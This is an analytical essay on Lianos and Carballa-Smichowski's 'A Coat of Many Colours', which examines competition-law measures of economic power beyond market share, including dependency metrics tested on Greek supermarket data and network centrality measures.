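# Measuring Economic Power Beyond Market Share: Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski's "A Coat of Many Colours"

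## What market share misses, and the forms of power the article names

*A Coat of Many Colours* (2022) is an article by Ioannis Lianos and Bruno Carballa-Smichowski in the *Journal of Competition Law and Economics* on how competition authorities should identify and measure the power of firms. These public bodies act against cartels, harmful mergers and abuses by powerful firms. Much of their work depends on first establishing whether a firm has power, since the same contract term can be harmless from a small firm and unlawful from a dominant one. They usually look for market power, which is a firm's ability to keep prices profitably above the competitive level. Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski argue that this concept fits digital business badly, because power there often shows up in something other than the price and output of one product.

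According to its abstract, "A Coat of Many Colours" classifies forms of economic power that reach beyond competition within a single market and proposes new metrics for two of them. Panopticon power comes from what a firm can observe. Power from differential dependency between value co-creators arises when contributors to a joint product depend on each other unequally. The paper also tests the dependency metric and reports that it could reduce both false positives (finding a firm dominant when it is not) and false negatives (missing dominance where it exists).

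Lianos was then a law professor at University College London and head of the Hellenic Competition Commission, Greece's competition authority. He had started at the commission in about September 2019, according to a newsletter that Tax Research UK reposted. Carballa-Smichowski worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The two had already circulated a forerunner, *Economic Power and New Business Models in Competition Law and Economics* (2021). Lianos's Greek post has some relevance to the argument because the commission tried out the dependency measure in its inquiry into supermarkets.

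### How an authority normally finds market power

An authority starts by defining the relevant market, the set of products and places close enough as substitutes to constrain each other. The standard tool is a thought experiment called the hypothetical monopolist test. Suppose one firm controlled all the dried pasta sold in Greece. The authority asks whether that firm would make more money by raising the price a little, typically by 5 or 10 per cent, and keeping it there. If so many shoppers would switch to rice that the rise would be unprofitable, the authority adds rice to the market and tests the two together. It stops at the smallest group of products for which the rise would be profitable.

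Suppose the monopolist sells 1,000 packets of pasta at €1.00 each, and each costs 60 cents to make, for a total profit of €400. At €1.05, the monopolist makes 45 cents per packet and needs to sell only 889 packets to make the same profit. If the price rise would lose the monopolist fewer than about 111 sales, pasta is a market by itself. Otherwise, the authority has defined the market too narrowly.

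The authority then adds up sales within the market boundary, usually in money, and calculates each firm's share. A high share suggests that customers have few alternatives, but it proves little alone. A pasta maker with 70 per cent of sales could not keep its prices high for long if newcomers could open factories next month. So before inferring power, the authority also looks at barriers to entry, such as large fixed costs or the trouble customers would have in switching. In EU law, the question is then whether the firm is dominant, meaning that it has the economic strength to act largely independently of competitors, customers and consumers.

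Market share is a rougher measure of market power than it looks, even for a product like pasta. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow points out that competition law uses market-share thresholds to test for market power, although nobody can say what level of market power a given threshold represents. Two firms may each hold half of their markets but differ greatly in their freedom to set prices, depending on how readily their customers leave. So part of what Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski criticize is an old weakness that digital business has made worse.

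### The same procedure applied to Google

The price-rise test cannot be applied to Google's search engine, because users pay nothing for it and 5 per cent of zero is zero. Li (2025), in *A Reconception of Power in Competition Law*, traces the practical effect to a 1997 merger case, Bertelsmann/Burda-HOS Lifeline, in which the European Commission doubted whether free online health information was a market at all. Li thinks the problem was the concept of power rather than a missing technique, since the Commission declared in the same year that it would consider any available evidence when defining markets. If power is the ability to raise a price, a firm that charges no price seems to have no power, and there is nothing to investigate. This is a guess about the Commission's reasons, though it fits the definition well. The Commission soon changed its mind and defined a market for free online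 music.

An authority could fix this in two obvious ways. It could replace the price rise with a fall in quality, and ask how many users would leave if Google collected somewhat more of their personal data. The economics consultancy Oxera, in *It's what you know about who you know*, accepts this in theory but doubts it would work in practice, because the data are hard to get and people who say they value privacy tend to disregard it when they make a choice. The authority could instead look at the price advertisers pay. Li objects that a firm's power over its users and its power over advertisers may differ in size. For example, TikTok does not directly replace Facebook as a social network, but the two may well compete for the same advertising budgets.

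Market share is ambiguous for a multi-sided platform such as Google. Google serves searchers, advertisers and websites, and each group's presence affects what the service is worth to the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it handled 90 per cent of searches and took 40 per cent of online advertising spending. Both figures would be correct market shares, one describing its position towards searchers and the other its position towards advertisers. In *The evolving concept of market power in the digital economy* (2022), a background note for an intergovernmental meeting on competition policy, the OECD secretariat warns against measuring only one side of a platform, especially where one side subsidises another. It warns equally against using a single platform-wide share, which hides the fact that some rivals are active on only one side.

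Entry barriers are harder to see when a firm's products depend on one another. Google also supplies a phone operating system, a browser and an app store, and other firms build devices and apps around them. Together they form an ecosystem, a group of firms whose products depend on one another but which no single firm fully controls. An authority that studied search alone might find a capable, well-funded newcomer but miss that it would have to reach people on phones and browsers where Google's search may be the default. In *A Framework to Analyze the Market Power of Mobile Ecosystems*, Stylianou attributes ecosystem power to this need for a challenger to enter at several levels at once. He would therefore measure the demand left to the whole ecosystem after its rivals have made their sales, instead of adding up positions market by market.

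Shares can also overstate power. When the European Commission reviewed Microsoft's purchase of Skype in 2011, it gave market shares little weight because the market was young and changing fast. In the Facebook/WhatsApp merger, it reasoned that frequent entry and short innovation cycles made high shares a poor sign of market power. The OECD secretariat reports both decisions. They matter for the dispute because they show that the Commission discounted its standard indicator long before anyone proposed a new one.

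### What existing practice can already do

Authorities have found free services dominant. In the Google Shopping case, the European Commission treated general search as a market, found Google dominant in it, and fined the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service. According to the OECD secretariat, the Commission measured shares by the number of searches because search was free, verifiable revenue per search was hard to obtain, and advertisers looked at search volumes when deciding where to spend. The Commission also noted that Google's share had been stable, which is significant in an industry where one would expect the leaders to change.

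The secretariat uses cases of this kind to argue that market power should remain a core guiding principle. The US Department of Justice named network effects (a service gains value as more people use it) and economies of scale as entry barriers in its 1998 complaint against Microsoft, and authorities still rely on both. They now also consider the role of data and how easily customers can use several services side by side. In its Delivery Hero/Baemin decision, the Korean authority looked at revenue, transactions on different sides of the platform, and visits to apps and websites. The secretariat's own definition of market power covers keeping quality below the competitive level as well as keeping prices above it.

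This is a good defence, and it seriously weakens the abstract's claim that the traditional concept "cannot engage with this new reality", because authorities do engage with it. A better measure of power would not have settled every dispute over Google either. The US Federal Trade Commission looked at the same favouring of Google's own services and voted unanimously to take no further action. As Li presents it, the two jurisdictions disagreed about whether the conduct was fair competition. They could still disagree about that even if they agreed completely on how powerful Google was.

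A narrower complaint survives this defence. The Commission chose search volume because it suited the case, although nothing in the definition of market power required that choice. Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski observe that new labels for powerful digital firms, such as "gatekeeper", have multiplied without a theoretical framework for deriving a metric. The secretariat partly agrees, finding the link between such labels and market power often unclear. Even a well-chosen share of searches measures Google's position against other search engines. It does not show how much a newspaper would lose if Google stopped sending it readers, or how much Google would lose without the newspaper.

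### The forms of power

Greece sent its own note to the meeting for which the secretariat was writing. The note is part of the OECD's *The Evolving Concept of Market Power in the Digital Economy* (2022), and its section on concepts builds on the article. The section starts with ordinary market power, which it treats as one form among several. A firm with this power affects prices or quantities by reducing competition from rivals that sell substitutes, as when Google competes with another search engine. Lianos elsewhere calls this horizontal power. The Greek authority distinguishes it from exclusionary or bottleneck power, the ability to shut rivals out. Lianos's *Value extraction and institutions in digital capitalism* (2023) gives operating systems, search engines, app stores and cloud services as examples of bottlenecks.

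*Vertical market power* concerns how firms that need each other divide money. A Greek note in the OECD's *Methodologies to Measure Market Competition* (2021) explains that firms compete horizontally for customers, but firms in the same supply chain or ecosystem also compete vertically for the largest share of the value they create together. The 2022 note illustrates this with three firms whose components make up one final product. Firm A's component is hard to replace, while B's and C's are easy to replace. A needs B and C because its component is worthless alone, but they need A more, so A charges a high price. B, which sells the finished product, cannot pass the whole cost on to consumers because a rival, D, sells a substitute. B and C therefore end up with less.

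In this example the consumer may see little change in price while A takes most of the gain, and an authority that examined only the market for the finished product could miss this. A defender of the standard method can fairly reply that A would have a large share of a market defined around its component. But that share measures A's strength against other makers of the component, not what A stands to lose if B and C walk away. Two component makers with identical shares may differ a great deal in how much they stand to lose, and the case for a separate concept rests on this difference.

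Lianos (2024), in *Minding Competition in Complex Adaptive Social Systems*, which draws partly on the article, discusses power from resource dependence and gives Google News as an example of a mixed relation. Google News and publishers depend on each other because publishers' articles attract users to Google News, and Google News sends publishers readers who would not have visited them directly. They also compete for the same users and advertising revenue. Shares of a news market or a search market don't describe this relation very well.

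*Architectural power* is the ability to influence how an industry or ecosystem is organised. Lianos and McLean (2023), in *Competition Law, Big Tech, and Financialisation*, ascribe it to Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, which have positioned themselves to shape the structure of ecosystems and the allocation of value among participants. Google's app store rules would be an example, since they determine what a developer may sell there and on what terms, whatever Google's share of apps. Such rule-making is not bad in itself, so an authority that found architectural power would still have to examine how the firm used it. Lianos, Eller and Kleinschmitt (2026), who cite the article for the concept in *Towards a Legal Theory of Digital Ecosystems*, accept that ecosystems need private rules to function and produce social value, and they criticise accounts that treat those rules only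 as power.

The Greek note defines *panopticon power* as the strategic use of information that a firm obtains through its privileged position in an ecosystem or value chain. For example, a company that runs an online marketplace might see which of its sellers' products are becoming popular and launch its own versions. In slides for a meeting at UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, Lianos (2024) defines the term more loosely as being at the centre of a network. A firm can be at the centre of a network without having useful information about it, as a parcel carrier may be if it doesn't know what is in the parcels.

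Two further forms come from the sociology in the 2024 paper. *Agenda-setting power* is control over which options other people consider, and the slides add the manipulation of preferences in personalised markets. A search engine has this power to the extent that shoppers choose among the first few results. *Disciplinary power*, which Lianos takes from the philosopher Michel Foucault, works through constant surveillance by an unseen observer, so people adjust their behaviour without being ordered to. Website owners who rewrite their pages to rank higher in a system they cannot inspect are in a somewhat similar position. The article offers no metric for either form.

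These forms overlap. Google's ranking of shops could count as a bottleneck, as architecture or as agenda-setting, depending on which effect is considered, and the slides also place central position and unequal information under architectural advantage. Lianos suggests simplifying the list by treating horizontal and bottleneck power as special cases of dependence. On his account, customers with no alternative depend on the monopolist, who uses a high price to take the larger part of the gain from trade. That seems right for horizontal power and plausible for bottlenecks, but it is harder to extend to agenda-setting. A shopper can switch from Google to another search engine in seconds, and so hardly depends on it, but may still never hear of a shop that Google placed on the fifth page.

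## Measuring how much firms depend on each other

The article's dependency metric takes its idea from a 1962 theory by the sociologist Richard Emerson. In that theory, as Lianos presents it, one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. A hotel depends more on a booking platform the more it needs the bookings and the harder it would be to get them elsewhere. On this account, power belongs to the relationship between two firms rather than to either firm alone. The same platform may have considerable power over a family hotel on a small island and almost none over an international chain.

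### Dependence between two firms

The platform needs hotels too, so a measure has to combine both parties' dependence on each other. In 2005, Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Jan Piskorski proposed two ways to do this. *Power imbalance* is the difference or ratio between the two dependences, and *mutual dependence* is their sum or average.

In an invented example, a hotel gets 60 per cent of its bookings from a platform, and the platform earns 0.5 per cent of its revenue from the hotel. The imbalance is the difference between the two shares, 0.595, and the mutual dependence is their sum, 0.605. If two firms each depend on the other for 60 per cent of their business, their imbalance is 0 and their mutual dependence is 1.2.

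Either quantity can mislead without the other. An imbalance of 0 also describes two firms that do 1 per cent of their business with each other. Those two could stop trading with little effect on either, while a quarrel between the 60 per cent firms might ruin both. Two firms that each depend on the other for about 30 per cent have the same mutual dependence as the hotel and the platform, although neither is the stronger party. Lianos expects the stronger party to take more of the joint gains as the imbalance grows. He adds that a firm with more resources may still lack power if it also needs the other side.

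The choice between a difference and a ratio matters too. If the hotel got only 6 per cent of its bookings from the platform and supplied 0.05 per cent of the platform's revenue, the ratio would still be 120 to 1. The difference would fall to about 0.06, which better reflects how much the hotel depends on the platform, since a hotel can survive losing 6 per cent of its bookings.

All these figures measure dependence by shares of business, which cover only half of Emerson's definition. They show how much trade passes between two firms but not how easily either could replace the other. Suppose the hotel left the platform and recovered three quarters of the lost bookings through rival sites and its own website. It would lose 15 per cent of its bookings instead of 60. The platform would lose less than 0.5 per cent, because most of the guests would book another hotel on the same site. The imbalance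 would then be about 0.15. For a hotel with ten years of guest reviews that it cannot take elsewhere, the imbalance might be much nearer to the original 0.595.

The Hellenic Competition Commission's *Computational Competition Law and Economics* (2021), a report that Lianos directed and Carballa-Smichowski contributed to, lists the signs of dependence that legal systems commonly use. They include the amount of business between the firms, investments made specifically for the relationship, a lack of outside options and high switching costs. Lianos points out that a rich party depends less on a resource than a poor one does, because it can afford to end the relationship if it dislikes its share of the gains.

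### From pairs to networks

Outside options are relations with third parties, so a pair of firms can't be studied entirely by itself. In 1983, Karen Cook, Emerson and two colleagues extended the theory to networks, which they distinguished by how one exchange affects another.

A hotel that sells a room through one platform cannot sell it for the same night through another. Cook and her colleagues call this a negative connection because one exchange replaces the other. Despite the name, it is good for the hotel, since each additional platform gives it an alternative to the first and so makes it less dependent on it.

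A positive connection exists when one exchange requires another. If the hotel's reservation software works with only one payment company, the hotel must use both or neither, which makes it harder to leave either one. Positive connections also run along a supply chain, from the wheat grower to the pasta maker to the supermarket. Lianos thinks these supply-chain connections can lower or raise dependence. A platform may bring in guests from countries where the hotel could never have advertised, and later become the hotel's only way to reach them.

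Firms can change the sign of a connection. For example, two colas are alternatives for a supermarket until advertising persuades enough shoppers to insist on one or the other. The supermarket then has to stock both, so it can no longer threaten to replace either supplier with the other.

Google News and news publishers need each other but also compete for readers, so the connections between them are both positive and negative. Counting the visits that Google News sends to a newspaper would therefore overstate how much the newspaper depends on it. If 30 of every 100 readers arrive through Google News, and 10 of those would otherwise have come directly, the newspaper would lose only 20 readers by leaving.

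Google's dependence on publishers is harder to measure because it varies with how many of them leave. Google News loses little if one newspaper leaves, since readers can find the same story in another, but it could not operate if they all left. Adding up Google's dependence on each publisher separately would give a figure close to zero and miss its dependence on them as a group. The same measurement problem arises with the hotels.

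### The article's dependency metric

The abstract of Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski's "A Coat of Many Colours" does not set out their dependency metric. Greece's 2022 note to the OECD sets out a metric of this kind, links to the article's numbered equations, and applies the metric to Greek supermarkets. The supermarket results therefore very probably come from the article's own test.

The metric starts from betweenness centrality, the share of the routes through a network that pass through a given firm. The reasoning is that the whole chain would suffer more from losing a firm that many routes pass through than from losing one that others can easily bypass. For a firm x in a chain of n firms, the formula is:

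SSBC(x) = BC(x)² / [BC(1)² + BC(2)² + … + BC(n)²]

BC is a firm's betweenness centrality, and SSBC stands for "share of square betweenness centrality". The Greek authority treats SSBC as the firm's share of all vertical power in the chain, counting suppliers and buyers together.

The Hellenic Competition Commission's research report compares two small supply chains. In the first, two suppliers sell through a single retailer. Every route to the consumer passes through the retailer, so its centrality is 1, and each supplier's is 0.5. The squares of these centralities are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.5. The retailer's share of power is 1 divided by 1.5, or 67 per cent, and each supplier has 17 per cent. In the second chain, the retailer has four suppliers with a centrality of 0.25 each, and its share rises to 80 per cent. This seems right, since a retailer with four suppliers depends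 less on any one of them.

Without the squaring, the retailer would get exactly half the power in both chains, because the suppliers' centralities always add up to 1. But the theory of dependence doesn't require a square rather than, say, a cube, which would raise the first retailer's share from 67 to 80 per cent. So the ranking of firms within a chain is more meaningful than the percentages.

A second indicator, the VHHI, describes the chain as a whole. It is a vertical version of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities often use to measure concentration in a market. The HHI is the sum of the squared market shares and runs up to 10,000 for a monopoly. The VHHI is the sum of the squares of the firms' shares of power. The 2022 note describes a high value as a sign of imbalance, which isn't always correct. One supplier facing one buyer would have 50 per cent of the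 power each, and the index would be 5,000 despite the equal split. The research report had used the coefficient of variation, which would be zero for this pair.

### The supermarket test

The Greek authority had data from its inquiry into basic consumer goods, which it completed in March 2021. For each supermarket, the data show total purchases from each supplier in 11 product categories from 2015 to 2019. The calculation has three steps:

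1. For each category, work out each supplier's share of sales and each supermarket's share of purchases, in money. These shares serve as the centralities.
2. Square them and divide each square by the total for all suppliers and supermarkets. This gives each firm's SSBC.
3. Square those results and add them up to get the VHHI.

The authority replaced the firms' names with numbers. Greece's 2021 note to the OECD adds the leading firm in each category, apparently for 2019.

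| Category | VHHI 2015 | VHHI 2019 | Leading firm | Its share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced bread | 6,185 | 5,454 | Supplier 52 | 65–75% |
| Breakfast cereals | 2,791 | 2,464 | Supplier 5 | 35–45% |
| Pasta | 3,321 | 3,720 | Supplier 63 | 55–65% |
| Cured meat | 2,299 | 2,053 | Supermarket 45 | 25–35% |
| Yogurt and yogurt desserts | 1,990 | 1,396 | Supermarket 45 | 25–35% |
| Feta cheese | 5,647 | 2,191 | Supplier 25 | 35–45% |
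| Pulses | 6,856 | 6,248 | Supplier 32 | 75–85% |
| Coffee | 6,996 | 5,803 | Supplier 18 | 75–85% |
| Soft drinks | 6,320 | 5,764 | Supplier 4 | 75–85% |
| Powdered laundry detergents | 2,791 | 6,231 | Supplier 78 | 75–85% |
| Toilet paper | 1,929 | 2,152 | Supplier 98 | 35–45% |

Suppliers lead in nine of the 11 categories, although public debate has mostly concerned the power of supermarkets, according to the 2021 note. The authority attributes the suppliers' lead to strong brands. It explains the two exceptions by supermarkets' own-label products, especially in cured meat, and by the wide spread of market shares among yogurt makers. The index also changed quickly in some categories, halving for feta in 2017 and more than doubling for detergent between 2016 and 2019.

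The claim about errors rests on two cases. In pasta, supplier 1 had 36 per cent of sales in 2019 but only 21 per cent of the power, which the Greek authority presents as a false positive that the metric could prevent. But the 2022 note gives the European Commission's threshold for dominance as 40 per cent, so neither measure would have classed supplier 1 as dominant and there was no error to correct. In the other case, supplier 63 had 55 per cent of the power, and the formula implies that it had about 58 per cent of sales, which puts it above 40 per cent on both measures.

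The false negative comes from soft drinks. Supplier 21 had 49.82 per cent of sales and 52 per cent of the power, so the two measures put it on opposite sides of a 50 per cent threshold that, according to the notes, some American courts use. The measures differ by only about two percentage points, and a court that also looked at entry barriers would be unlikely to decide a case on that difference. The notes are inconsistent about whether the figures are for 2018 or 2019. The figures fit 2018 better, because a chain whose strongest firm has 52 per cent of the power cannot reach the index of 5,764 reported for 2019.

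The Greek authority's explanation for these differences is a more serious problem. The authority says supplier 1 scores low because it sells mostly to supermarket 45, which divides its purchases more evenly between suppliers 1 and 63. That would be a good reason to call supplier 1 dependent, but it cannot explain the low score, because the calculation uses only each firm's total sales or purchases, not who trades with whom.

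For example, two pasta makers might each make half the sales in a market where two supermarkets each make half the purchases. If each maker sells equally to both supermarkets, every firm scores 25 per cent. The scores are the same if each maker sells only to a different supermarket, although a maker would then lose all its sales if its one customer left.

The size of the other firms lowers supplier 1's score. A firm's SSBC is higher than its market share only if that share exceeds the sum of the squared shares of all suppliers and supermarkets. Calculated from the published figures, that sum was about 0.62 in pasta, well above supplier 1's share of 0.36. In soft drinks it was about 0.48, just below supplier 21's share. The metric therefore reflects buyer concentration as well as market share. A supplier scores lower if a few large supermarkets do most of the buying.

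Authorities already consider how strong buyers are. Compass Lexecon's *Retail mergers with supplier power* cites the European Commission's 2004 merger guidelines, which accept that even a very high market share may not bring power after a merger. It gives supermarkets buying from farms as an example of strong buyers. The metric quantifies that judgement, but the result may be too low for the Greek supermarkets, some of which negotiate through buying groups. Two supermarkets with 20 per cent of purchases each add 0.08 to the sum of squares if counted separately, but 0.16 if counted as one buyer.

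It seems the authority could have made better use of the same data, which list purchases pair by pair. It could have calculated what share of supplier 1's pasta went to supermarket 45 and what share of supermarket 45's pasta came from supplier 1, then applied Casciaro and Piskorski's two quantities. Alviarez, Fioretti and colleagues (2025) keep this kind of information in *Navigating global supply chains* and adjust concentration indices for how rigid the links between buyers and suppliers are. In Colombian import data for 2011 to 2020, they find evidence of rising markups, driven mainly by exporters, and argue that industry-wide seller concentration misrepresents the trend.

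The problem may also be smaller outside supermarkets. The 2021 note suggests counting routes without weighting them by sales, for example to find how many production processes need one firm's know-how, or how much data can flow through an ecosystem without a given firm. A count of real routes would reflect who deals with whom. But this is still a proposal, and the test covers pasta and detergent rather than the digital businesses for which the article calls for new measures.

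### Ordinary dependence, thresholds and unequal contributions

Dependence is common in ordinary trade. A bakery that sells 70 per cent of its bread to one hotel depends heavily on the hotel, but few people would call the hotel a powerful firm. The bakery may have chosen the arrangement because one large order is cheaper to serve than fifty small ones. If a metric counted all dependence as power, it would show power almost everywhere.

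The Hellenic Competition Commission's research report partly answers this objection. It proposes that dominance in an ecosystem should require both control of an indispensable resource that partners cannot easily replicate and weak competition from other ecosystems. It also suggests a safe harbour where at least four other independent and comparable ecosystems offer partners an alternative at similar cost. The hotel would fail the first condition, since the bakery could sell to other hotels. This limit is sensible, but it applies before anyone calculates an SSBC, and to apply it authorities must answer the same questions about alternatives and entry that they already ask.

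Thresholds set for market shares, such as 40 or 50 per cent, also have no obvious meaning on the new scale, because the formula can give a monopolist a score well below 100 per cent. A pasta monopolist that sold to four equal supermarkets would score 80 per cent, and one that sold to a single supermarket would score 50. The 2022 note compares the metric with market shares on the mistaken assumption that both are shares of market power, so that a monopolist would have 100 per cent.

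The Greek authority concedes most of this in the 2021 note. It says that suitable thresholds would have to come from separate empirical work, that the comparisons are only illustrations, and that the whole analysis is a "first effort". The concession is fair, but it removes much of the support for the claim about errors, because both cases depend on borrowed thresholds. Market-share thresholds are also poorly founded, as Kaplow's criticism implied, so the metric is no worse in this respect, but it hasn't been shown to be better.

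Showing that would take an independent sign of power, such as the prices that suppliers and supermarkets negotiate. The Greek inquiry had some of these prices, and in a separate statistical study it found that supermarkets with larger market shares paid lower purchase prices. Suppliers with larger shares got better terms in half the versions of the model that tested this. The next step would be to test whether SSBC predicts those prices better than market share does, but the notes include no such comparison. In the notes, bargaining power on the new measure is highly correlated with suppliers' market shares, which suggests that any improvement would be modest.

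The last objection is that an unequal split of the gains may not be evidence of power. A supplier that keeps most of the profit may have spent years developing a product that shoppers want, while its partners supplied cardboard boxes. In the 2022 note, dependency "is observed from the way" the parties divide the value. Taken literally, this is circular, because a large share would be evidence of power and power would then explain the large share. The formula only partly avoids this circularity. It measures sales in money, so a supplier that raises its price without losing customers will score higher, whether the increase reflects its bargaining position or a better product.

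Pani and Tripathy (2023), in *The power of embeddedness*, offer the best answer to this objection. They build a rival index, nodal power, from firms' dependencies on one another. They find, through formal analysis and simulation, that a firm with less nodal power is likely to receive less of the value even when it contributes equally. Bizzarri, in *Multilateral Market Power in Input-output Networks*, derives firms' markups from their position in a network, using a model in which firms influence the prices of both their inputs and their outputs. So position can produce an unequal split by itself, at least in theory. Testing whether it did so for supplier 63 would require data on costs and investment, which the purchase records don't contain.

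Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2021 Greece* (2022) reports that, after these results, the Greek authority saw no need for regulatory intervention at that stage and planned another inquiry in two years. Meanwhile, it would set up a task force to report on competition in the sector every year and to measure the bargaining power of supermarket chains and their suppliers.

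## Measuring a firm's place in a network and its view of others

The Greek supermarket calculation used each firm's total sales or purchases in place of betweenness centrality, so it ignored who traded with whom. Lianos reviews several measures from network research that do take this into account, as possible evidence of economic power. These measures also matter for panopticon power, the other form for which the article proposes a metric, because what a firm can observe depends partly on its position among other firms.

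### Three measures on one small network

Suppose that firms a1, a2 and a3 all trade with one another, and so do b1, b2 and b3. The two groups are connected only through a broker, X, which trades with a1 and b1.

*Degree centrality* is the number of links a firm has. Firm a1 has three links (to a2, a3 and X), while X has only two. By this measure, X is one of the least important firms in the network.

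*Betweenness centrality* counts the pairs of other firms whose shortest connection runs through a given firm. That connection runs through X for all nine pairs of an a firm and a b firm. It runs through a1 for eight pairs, because a2 and a3 each need a1 to reach X, b1, b2 and b3.

*Closeness centrality* reflects how few steps a firm needs to reach all the others. X needs 10 steps in total, one each to a1 and b1 and two each to the other four firms. Its score is the number of other firms, six, divided by this total, or 0.60. Firm a1 needs 11 steps and scores 0.55.

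The sociologist Ronald Burt called a gap like the one between these groups a structural hole, and argued that whoever bridges it can profit. X could charge for introductions, hold back an offer or distort it on the way. Lianos points out that a platform can have high betweenness without many links.

The Hellenic Competition Commission's research report used an unusual definition of betweenness, which counts a supplier as lying on every route that starts with it. This is why two suppliers facing a single retailer scored 0.5 each. On the usual definition, a firm must lie between two others, so both suppliers would score zero and the retailer would hold all the power. The commission's version gives a more sensible answer, since a retailer without suppliers has nothing to sell, but its scores can't be compared with those in other studies.

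### What one new link can change

Now suppose that a2 and b2 start trading directly. The b firms have the same scores as the matching a firms.

| Firm | Links before | Links after | Betweenness before | Betweenness after | Closeness before | Closeness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| a1 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| a2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
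| a3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

X's betweenness falls from 9 to 2. It scores one point for still connecting a1 with b1, and half a point each for a1 with b3 and a3 with b1, because the old and new routes for those two pairs are equally long. Its degree and closeness stay the same, so an authority that tracked only those two measures would miss the loss.

Lianos draws on work by the sociologist Robert Leik to argue that firms bargain from the positions they have but also try to change them. They add and cut links, and negotiate over who occupies which position and under what rules. X might respond to the new link by buying a2, or by refusing to serve any firm that deals directly with the other group.

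Leik also found that a single new link has less effect on the overall differences in power in a larger network of the same density. Weaker firms there need several changes to achieve what one would in a small network. Lianos thinks this matters for digital markets, where established networks already benefit from their size.

But an incumbent broker that owes its position to a single gap in the network can lose most of that position in one deal, however large the network is. If each group had ten firms instead of three, all trading with one another within the group, X would start with 100 pairs, and the link between a2 and b2 would leave it with 9.

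But this calculation assumes that a2 and b2 will carry their neighbours' trade. If they use the new link only for themselves, X loses one pair out of nine. The same is true of most sellers on an online marketplace, who do not open a route for other sellers when they find a regular customer outside it.

### Central firms on which nobody depends

If the a firms have nothing that the b firms want, X's nine pairs give it no power. Lianos accepts this and argues that a central position establishes power only if it makes others depend on the central firm, directly or indirectly. Power also depends on whether trade with one partner replaces trade with another or requires it. He cites Karen Cook and her colleagues, who warn that terms such as centrality and density have no substantive meaning of their own, so a researcher has to show what they mean in each setting.

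A network map can also overstate dependence because it shows only the links that exist, not the ones firms could easily make. If a1 could hire another broker in an afternoon, X would have little power, but its betweenness would still be 9 until a1 did so.

Gal and Agranat (2026) use the term "hub power" for the influence of participants with vastly more connections than average. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose unsubstantiated accusations the platform Chess.com quickly took up. They attribute his influence over the platform to his position in its network. That may be right, but a famous player also has many fans who might follow him elsewhere. If Chess.com gave way because it feared losing those fans, its dependence on Carlsen explains the episode at least as well as his centrality does.

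### An early trial on search engines

The idea of using centrality in competition analysis long predates the article. Sheu and Carley (2001), in *Monopoly Power on the Web*, studied the 19 most visited search sites of the time. No search engine covered the whole web, so many sites offered links to their rivals' results. Every month from August to December 2000, the researchers entered four search terms at each site, ranging from "travel" to a meaningless string of letters, and recorded which of the other 18 sites the site linked to.

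Yahoo was among the top four sites on every measure of centrality and also had the largest audience, reaching 47 per cent of surveyed users. MSN, Microsoft's site, reached 35.8 per cent but had no centrality, according to Sheu and Carley. They said the same of Go, which reached 19.1 per cent, although three other sites link to it in their data. Google was among the most central sites on two measures but was not among the top four by audience.

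The MSN result shows that centrality can fail badly as a test of power. MSN did not link to its rivals, and the owner of a site with a large audience has good reason not to send users away. Sheu and Carley themselves thought MSN might raise competition concerns because Microsoft tied the site to its web browser. An authority that relied on centrality would have overlooked MSN, which had the second-largest audience and a powerful parent company.

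Sheu and Carley wondered whether central sites would later gain larger audiences. Google's audience did grow enormously, but AltaVista, DirectHit and Open Directory also ranked among the most central sites on at least one measure. All three have since disappeared, so Google's success only weakly supports the idea.

Sheu and Carley also adjusted a concentration index, the HHI, for links between sites. The ordinary HHI, based on audience shares, averaged 1,163, which counted as moderately concentrated under the US merger guidelines of the time. They then added to each site's audience the audience of every site that linked to it, and recalculated the shares. The adjusted index was 870, low enough to count as unconcentrated.

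This adjustment greatly overstates the reach of a site that receives links. If a site that reaches 47 per cent of users links to one that reaches 6 per cent, the smaller site's potential audience becomes 53 per cent, larger than the linking site's. This would be realistic only if every user followed the link. Counts of actual clicks, which platforms now routinely record, would have given a much better estimate.

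### Beyond shortest paths

In *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) review the available methods and sort them into six families. They note that one of these, centrality, uses only the pattern of relations and leaves out a firm's wealth, size and authority.

Betweenness also counts only the shortest routes, which is a well-known weakness. *Flow betweenness* instead measures how much of the greatest possible flow between two firms goes through a third. Suppose every link in the seven-firm network can carry one lorry a day. After a2 and b2 begin to trade, any a firm can send two lorries a day to any b firm, and one of them must go through X. At full capacity, X therefore still carries half of the traffic between the groups, although its ordinary betweenness has fallen from 9 to 2. Ordinary betweenness suits a trade in which each extra middleman adds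 a large cost, while flow betweenness suits one in which capacity is scarce.

Another version of betweenness treats goods or information as wandering through the network at random. Abeltino and colleagues report that it often distinguishes well between positions but is very slow to calculate for large networks. This makes it hard for an authority to use when studying a platform with millions of users.

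Game-theoretic methods measure how often a participant's support decides an outcome. If three shareholders own 49, 49 and 2 per cent of a company and decisions need a majority, any two of them can win, so the smallest shareholder has as much power as each of the other two despite its smaller stake. Concentration measures describe how unequally control is distributed across a network. Flow-based measures trace influence along chains, such as a parent company's control of its subsidiaries' subsidiaries. Optimisation methods identify the cheapest way to gain control of a target, and hybrid methods combine the game-theoretic and flow-based approaches.

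Many of these methods come from the study of company ownership, where a link has a clear meaning because a share carries a vote. A link between an app developer and an app store has no fixed meaning, so before using any of the six families on a digital ecosystem, an authority would have to decide whether a link stands for money, users, data or technical compatibility. That choice could change the ranking of firms.

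### Panopticon power

Because trade passes through it, X also knows what the a firms sell, what the b firms pay and which offers fail, and this knowledge is the basis of panopticon power.

The name "panopticon" comes from a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century, where a watchman in a central tower could see into every cell without being seen. Michel Foucault later used it as a model of disciplinary power. The Hellenic Competition Commission's research report takes the concept from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states use the hubs of international networks. The report applies it to firms that gain an information advantage from their position.

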